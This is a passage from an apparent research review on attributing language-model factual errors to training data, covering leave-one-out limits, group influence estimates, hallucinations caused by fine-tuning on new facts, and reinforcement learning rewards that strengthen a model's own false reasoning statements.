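If a fact has only one source, deleting that document should remove the fact from the model. A method that gives the document a low score has measured its influence badly, and better gradients can help. But if a fact has fifty sources, the true leave-one-out effect of each may be close to zero, and then a low score is correct. CATT still counts it as a failure because it tests whether a method finds the documents that state the fact, not whether it predicts the effect of removing one of them.

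The factor $1-p$ makes the gradient small when a model already predicts a sentence with confidence. This can be a reasonable estimate of the effect of one more copy, since the model has little more to learn from it. Removing the factor makes it easier to find all the copies together, but it doesn't mean that any one of them was necessary for the model to learn the fact.

Two invented examples show how the leave-one-out question can mislead even when every measurement is perfect. Suppose that twenty web pages copy the same mistake and say a bridge opened in 1911, when it opened in 1921. Any five copies are enough to teach a model the wrong year. With at least five in the corpus, it answers "1911" with probability 0.90, and with fewer it does so with probability 0.10. The leave-one-out effect of each page is then

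$$0.90 - 0.90 = 0$$

The twenty individual effects still add up to zero, although removing all twenty pages would lower the probability by 0.80. Removing fifteen pages would change nothing, while removing sixteen would prevent the error. There are 4,845 ways to choose sixteen pages out of twenty, and none is more correct than another. A search for the most influential page would return whichever page happened to score highest because of noise.

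Now suppose that one page correctly says a town's museum is in the Old Mill, and another correctly says that the Old Mill in a different town burned down in 1931. A model that has trained on both says, with probability 0.90, that the museum burned down in 1931. Without either page, the probability is 0.10. Each page's effect is

$$0.10 - 0.90 = -0.80$$

so each gets full credit for the error. The two effects add up to −1.60, but removing both pages lowers the probability by only 0.80, and no probability could fall by 1.60. Deleting either page would prevent the error, yet neither contains a false statement, and neither would have misled the model by itself.

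### Measuring documents as a group

The obvious remedy is to measure the influence of a group of documents together. *STRIDE* (2026) defines attribution for any set of documents, with leave-one-out as the case of a single document. But researchers usually estimate a group's influence by adding its members' individual scores, and STRIDE's method also assumes that effects add up. According to *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026), such sums can overcount near-duplicates.

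Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, add a correction for each pair of documents. For a group $S$, the estimated change in the loss on an answer is

$$\text{removing } S: \; \sum_{i \in S} a_i + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j \in S} b_{ij} \qquad\quad \text{adding } S: \; -\sum_{i \in S} a_i + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j \in S} b_{ij}$$

Here $a_i$ is the ordinary influence estimate for removing document $i$, and $b_{ij}$ measures how similarly documents $i$ and $j$ affect the answer. The value of $b_{ij}$ is usually positive when the two documents repeat each other and negative when they push the model in opposite directions.

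For ten identical pages with $a = 0.10$ and $b = 0.004$ (again invented numbers), the simple sum predicts that removing them would raise the loss on the false answer by 1.0. The ten pages form 100 ordered pairs, including each page with itself, which add ½ × 100 × 0.004 = 0.2, so the corrected estimate is 1.2. For adding ten more copies, the simple sum predicts that the loss would fall by 1.0, but the corrected estimate is only 0.8. The sum therefore underestimates the effect of removing duplicates and overestimates the effect of adding them.

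Heo and colleagues compared several estimates with actual retraining on groups of similar examples, using six combinations of datasets and small models. Their correction ranked the groups most accurately in all six. In another experiment, they used influence scores to choose about 13,500 training examples for Llama-3.1-8B. Choosing the examples with the highest individual scores gave an average test result of 57.3, compared with 63.0 for a random choice and 66.9 for the corrected method. In the experiments with smaller models, the highest-scoring examples were largely redundant. For the same reason, a search for the source of an error may return ten versions of one page as its top ten documents.

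A group's total can also hide opposing effects within the group. If thirty pages push a model towards a false date and thirty push it away, the total may be close to zero, as it would be for sixty irrelevant pages. Choi, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *Groups Don't Move as One*, divided groups of training examples into clusters to reveal such differences. In one group of handwritten digits, removing one cluster would have had the opposite effect on the model's loss for several digits from removing the other. Giving each cluster its own weight also improved the estimates. But the researchers judged accuracy by adjusting a finished model instead of retraining it, and their models were small image classifiers.

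None of these corrections would work in the example of the twenty copies. They estimate a group's effect from small changes to a finished model, but in that example nothing changes until someone removes the sixteenth page, so every $a_i$ and $b_{ij}$ could be close to zero.

Other researchers look for the smallest set of training examples whose removal would change a model's output. For the bridge, that set has sixteen pages. *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed* (2023) describes a program that searches for such a set for text classifiers. Unlike a ranking, which always has a top entry, the program can report that it found no such set. But it estimates a set's effect by adding up the effects of the individual examples. For the bridge, all twenty individual effects are zero, so the program would probably miss the sixteen pages.

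Being able to reverse a prediction by changing a small set of training examples doesn't prove that those examples were misleading either. In *Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction*, Yang, Xu and Yu (2023) found that changing the labels of fewer than 2% of the training examples could always reverse a simple two-way classifier's prediction, even a correct one.

### The same data can produce different models

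Even with the right group of documents, a single retraining run can give the wrong answer. In the FTRACE-TREX test, the original model got all 50 facts right. When Yu and colleagues retrained it on the same data, changing only the random choices, it got about 86% of them right on average. If someone had deleted a page about one of those facts and retrained once, the new model would have had roughly a 1 in 7 chance of getting the fact wrong even if the page had no effect. Sindlinger and colleagues list sensitivity to this randomness and missed group effects among the weaknesses of leave-one-out measurements.

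*Distributional Training Data Attribution* treats each training run as a random draw from all the models that the same data could produce. A document's influence is then the difference between the distribution of models trained with it and the distribution trained without it. On this view, leave-one-out retraining is a sound but noisy test of that influence.

Overcoming the noise can take many training runs. Suppose a model gives a false date in 50% of runs with a certain page and 40% without it. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need nearly 400 runs with the page and as many without it. If the rates were 50% and 49%, they would need about 39,000 of each. For the 2,550 runs in *LoRIF*, Li and colleagues reduced the noise by starting the models they compared from the same weights and training them on data in the same order.

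Averages can also miss an effect. Suppose every model trained with a certain page in the corpus gives the false date a probability of about 0.5. Without the page, half of the models give it 0.05 and half give it 0.95. The average is the same, but the page makes a large difference to any particular model. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* reports something similar for a small model that fits a curve to data points. Removing one point shifted the average prediction most, while removing a neighbouring point shifted the average only modestly but made the predictions vary much more from run to run. It also reports that, in a network that recognises handwritten digits, removing some examples changed the spread of results with little change in the average.

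### A better question

"Which document caused this error?" assumes that there is one document and that it either caused the error or didn't. A better question names a set of documents and asks how much removing them would change the probability of the false answer across many training runs. For a set $S$, that is

$$\Delta(S) = \Pr(\text{false answer} \mid \mathcal{D} \setminus S) - \Pr(\text{false answer} \mid \mathcal{D})$$

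It should also state the answer the model ought to have given, because a model can stop making one error and start making another. Ladhak and colleagues needed such an alternative to compare wrong summaries with corrected ones.

In the bridge example, suppose that removing the sixteen false pages lowers the probability of "1911" from 0.90 to 0.10. If the probability of "1921" rises from 0.05 to 0.85, the false pages had been overriding a fact that the model could otherwise recall. If it rises only to 0.10, the model mostly gives other wrong years. In that case, the false pages did cause the answer "1911", but the true date was also missing or too rare to learn, so preventing the error would also require adding text that states the true date. The probability of "1911" falls by 0.80 in both cases, so that change alone doesn't distinguish them.

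Even twenty pages form more than a million possible sets, so researchers have to choose a few to test, such as all the pages that state the false claim and all the pages that an influence method ranks highly. Testing both is useful because they can differ greatly. In the FTRACE-TREX experiment, the examples that EK-FAC chose after the repairs had the largest effect on the model, but they included only 28% of the examples that stated the facts.

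## Errors learned after pretraining: new true facts and the model's own false statements

Searching the pretraining corpus for a false document may not reveal the cause of an error, because a model can also pick up errors in later training. Learning a new fact at this stage can make the model's answers about other facts less accurate, even if the new fact is true. The model can also learn from false statements that it wrote itself during training.

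### True facts that cause errors about other facts

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2-S on short questions and answers about facts from Wikidata, a public database. To find out which facts the model already knew, they collected 170 of its answers to each question, varying the example questions in the prompt. They classed a fact as unknown if none of the answers was right. They made training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested the fine-tuned models on facts outside those sets.

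The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than it learned to answer questions about known ones. Accuracy on other questions usually peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when the model had learned few of the unknown facts. Leaving those facts out made almost no difference at that point. After 50 passes the model had learned all of them, and training on them had clearly reduced its accuracy on other questions. When the training set contained only unknown facts, accuracy on facts the original model had reliably known fell from 95.6% at the early stopping point to 55.8% after 50 passes.

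Across all the training sets, a simple formula roughly predicted test accuracy in percent:

$$\text{accuracy} \approx 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u$$

Here $k$ is the number of known training facts that the model answers correctly, divided by the size of the training set, and $u$ is the same fraction for unknown facts. If half the set is unknown, learning all of that half lowers the predicted accuracy by 8.3 × 0.5, or about 4.2 points. In the experiment with such a set, accuracy fell 4.2 points, from 43.0% at the early stopping point to 38.8%.

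Performance also fell on kinds of question that were absent from the training set, although the coefficient for unknown facts was smaller, at −3.0. Learning where an obscure place is could therefore contribute to a wrong answer about who founded a company, even if no training example mentions the company or the wrong name.

### Learning to guess, or interference?

Gekhman and colleagues suggest that unknown examples teach a model to give answers that have no basis in what it knows. When they replaced the answers in these examples with "I don't know", accuracy on the questions the model chose to answer stayed at 61.8% however long training continued. But this change also removed the new facts, so the harm could have come from either learning to guess or storing the facts.

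There is more direct evidence that models learn from unfamiliar training examples how to guess. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions. In one training set, the answers to unfamiliar questions were half B and half C. As the test questions became less familiar, the model's answers approached the same split. When the answers to unfamiliar training questions were instead spread evenly over A to D, the model's answers approached that distribution. The mix of answers across the whole set of unfamiliar examples caused this pattern, so no single example could explain why the model wrongly answered B.

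Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues confirmed the original effect on Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), but they favour a different explanation. In their main experiment, accuracy on known facts outside the training set fell by about 15 points as a model learned 8,000 new ones, but didn't fall when they left the new facts out. They then taught the model 10,000 invented places and their countries, varying how closely the names resembled those of real cities. "Bergadena", for example, combines parts of Bergamo and Pasadena.

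| Invented names | Similarity to real cities inside the model | Fall in accuracy on real places |
|---|---|---|
| Random codes | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Blended names with two parts replaced by code | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Blended names with one part replaced by code | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Blended names | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

With a million invented places, the fall was 39 points for blended names and at most 4 for random codes. Kaplan and colleagues explain this as interference between stored facts. In their simplified model of memory, learning that Bergadena is in Greece also pushes the answer for Milan towards Greece, in proportion to

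$$k_{\text{Bergadena}} \cdot k_{\text{Milan}}$$

where each $k$ is the list of numbers that represents the name inside the model. A random code has less in common with "Milan", so it pushes Milan's answer less.

This is good evidence against the idea that all unknown facts do equal harm. It doesn't rule out learned guessing, because a habit of guessing could also spread most easily to names that look similar. The two explanations may apply to different errors. Kaplan and colleagues counted only questions that the model had answered correctly before fine-tuning, while the pattern Kang and colleagues found was strongest on questions the model had never been able to answer.

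Learned guessing seems to matter in more ordinary training data. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen 3 4B on example conversations and varied only the share of factual claims that the original model could recall. Asked for 500 biographies, the model refused 214 times after training on known claims alone, but only 4 times after training on unknown ones, although both training sets contained 302 refusals. Of the claims it made, 51.8% were supported in the first case and 39.1% in the second. Some of the unknown claims may have been false, since the method checked only whether the model could recall them.

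Researchers also disagree about what changes inside the model. Dang, Hu and colleagues found in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) that fine-tuned models became less accurate as they paid less attention to the name in a question. The harm was greatest when every training example of one kind, such as people's university subjects, was new to the model. But Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues found in *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) that attention patterns stayed stable in a small model while it rapidly lost old facts, and they reproduced the loss in a network with no attention mechanism.

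Whichever explanation is right, developers can prevent much of the harm without deleting the new facts. Kaplan and colleagues added a penalty for moving too far from the output probabilities of an earlier copy of the model. This cut the 15-point fall to about 2 points, and the model still learned nearly as many new facts. Dang and colleagues repaired much of the damage by adding a small amount of material the model already knew late in training.

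### How a reward reaches a false statement

In reinforcement learning, much of the training text comes from the model itself. Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, studied a common method called GRPO. For each question, their models wrote eight outputs, each with some reasoning and a final answer. A program checked only the answer. GRPO compares each output's reward $R_i$ with the rewards of the other outputs to the same question:

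$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{standard deviation}(R)}$$

Training makes the whole output, including its reasoning, more likely if the advantage $A_i$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. In the paper's example, a model correctly answers "Mount Everest" after writing and then retracting the claims that the mountain is in Arizona and is 3,000 metres tall. The reward still reinforces both claims.

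Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. If only one of the eight outputs is correct, its advantage is (1 − 0.125)/0.331, or about 2.65. If seven are correct, each has an advantage of only about 0.38. Training therefore reinforces a false statement about seven times as strongly when it appears in the only correct output to a hard question as when it appears in one of seven correct outputs. This may explain Atmakuru and Goyal's finding that models generally learned falsehoods most strongly from the hardest questions.

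In samples of correct outputs, 27% to 55% of the sentences in the reasoning contained such a falsehood, depending on the model and the questions. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) also reports that rewarding only the final answer increases false statements in reasoning, sometimes even when that answer is correct.

### Six models and their own falsehoods

Atmakuru and Goyal trained six open models from the Qwen and Olmo families on general trivia and, separately, on questions about a collection of stories and articles. They used an AI model to find false statements in correct outputs and turn each into a multiple-choice question, with the falsehood as one of the options. They then gave these questions to checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. The memorization score of a falsehood $h$ is

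$$m(h) = \frac{1}{T-p}\sum_{j=p+1}^{T} a(M_j, h) - a(M_p, h)$$

where $M_p$ is the last checkpoint before the model trained on the falsehood, $M_T$ is the final checkpoint, and $a$ is 1 if a checkpoint picks the falsehood and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a model writes a falsehood between the third and fourth of eight checkpoints. If the third doesn't pick it and four of the five later ones do, the score is 4/5 − 0 = 0.8. An average score of 0.05 over many falsehoods would mean that recall had risen by 5 percentage points.

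Recall of rewarded falsehoods rose by 4.83 points on average, and it rose for every model on both sets of questions. Recall of falsehoods that the models wrote in answer to questions outside the training set, which earned no reward, rose by 0.17 points on average. Recall of falsehoods from outputs with wrong final answers mostly stayed flat or fell, by about 2 points on average for the trivia questions. The increase therefore probably came from the reward, and not just from practice with similar questions.

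Retracting a false statement made almost no difference. On the trivia questions, the scores for retracted and unretracted falsehoods differed by at most 0.18 points for any model. An AI model labeled which statements were retracted, and a manual check found about one label in ten wrong. Those errors would make a real difference look smaller, but they probably wouldn't hide a large one.

When the researchers replaced one of the options with "None of the above", the models chose that answer 7.23 points less often after training on the rewarded falsehoods than before. Training on unrewarded falsehoods produced no consistent change. The increase in recall lasted through a second pass over the training questions, and a penalty for drifting from the starting model reduced it only slightly.

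### How much did the reward add?

A multiple-choice test doesn't measure how often a model would state a falsehood when answering freely. Picking a falsehood from a list is easier than producing it, and most of the lists didn't include the truth. The researchers checked 200 trivia questions by hand and found the true answer among the options in 39. On those, the model's choices of the truth fell from 27 to 15, and its choices of the falsehood rose from 8 to 14. Training on the falsehood also sharply raised the probability that the model would write it after the original question. These checks suggest that the effect isn't just a product of the test format, but neither gives a rate of errors in free answers.

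Just before the reward training on these falsehoods, the models already picked 35% to 48% of the trivia falsehoods and 61% to 80% of the falsehoods about the stories. The reward explains the later increase of a few points, but the original mistakes may have come from missing data or interference in earlier training.

Ordinary test scores would not have revealed the problem. Over two passes, the models' accuracy on new trivia questions rose by about 3 points on average, even as the models became more likely to pick their own false statements.

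### The records needed to trace later training

The first step is to find out when the error appeared, which requires checkpoints from before and after each stage of training. If a model answered a question correctly before fine-tuning and wrongly afterwards, the fine-tuning probably caused the error, and there is no need to search the pretraining corpus. The next step would be to retrain from the earlier checkpoint without the unfamiliar facts. This requires the full fine-tuning set, including examples unrelated to the error, and a record of how long the model trained on it.

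For reinforcement learning, developers would have to save the complete text of every sampled output, including the reasoning, in addition to the questions and correct answers. They would also have to save each output's reward and the rewards of the other outputs for the same question. Without the rewards, an investigator could find the false statement but could not tell whether training had made it more or less likely.

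This is easy for a small experiment. About 3,600 questions with eight outputs each give roughly 29,000 outputs, and eight evenly spaced checkpoints would narrow the search for a sudden change to about 3,600 outputs. A large commercial run would produce far more text, but developers could save only a sample or only the outputs on factual subjects.

*Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) shows how such records can be used and how incomplete ones limit the analysis. Nautiyal used extra rewards to strengthen a small model's habit of answering the nonsense word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT". In an earlier, closely matched experiment, retraining without the outputs that had earned the extra reward made the habit less common by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points in three runs. Removing the same number of other outputs at random had no effect. But the training logs for the main experiment held only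 hashes, short codes that can't be turned back into text, so Nautiyal had to generate new outputs from a saved checkpoint to study them individually.

Gradient-based scores were a poor substitute for retraining. In two of the three main runs, the best method designed to find the cause did no better than ranking training steps by gradient size, without reference to "QZXBT".

Retraining is also more complicated here than with a fixed corpus. *RL-IF* (2026) divides an output's influence into two effects. The optimization effect is its influence through weight updates, and the sampling effect is its influence through the outputs that the model later generates and trains on. Deleting a false statement from a saved log and training on the remaining text would miss the sampling effect. To account for that effect, the developer would have to restart from a checkpoint and let the model generate new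 outputs.

Outsiders can study how post-training changes a model's answers if its developer releases checkpoints from each stage. Ai2 has done so for OLMo 3, and Becker and colleagues found that the 7-billion-parameter model refused 9 of 500 requests for biographies after supervised fine-tuning, 200 after preference training and 229 after reinforcement learning. They couldn't make the same comparison for Qwen 3 because its developer, Alibaba, has not released the intermediate checkpoints or the post-training data mix.
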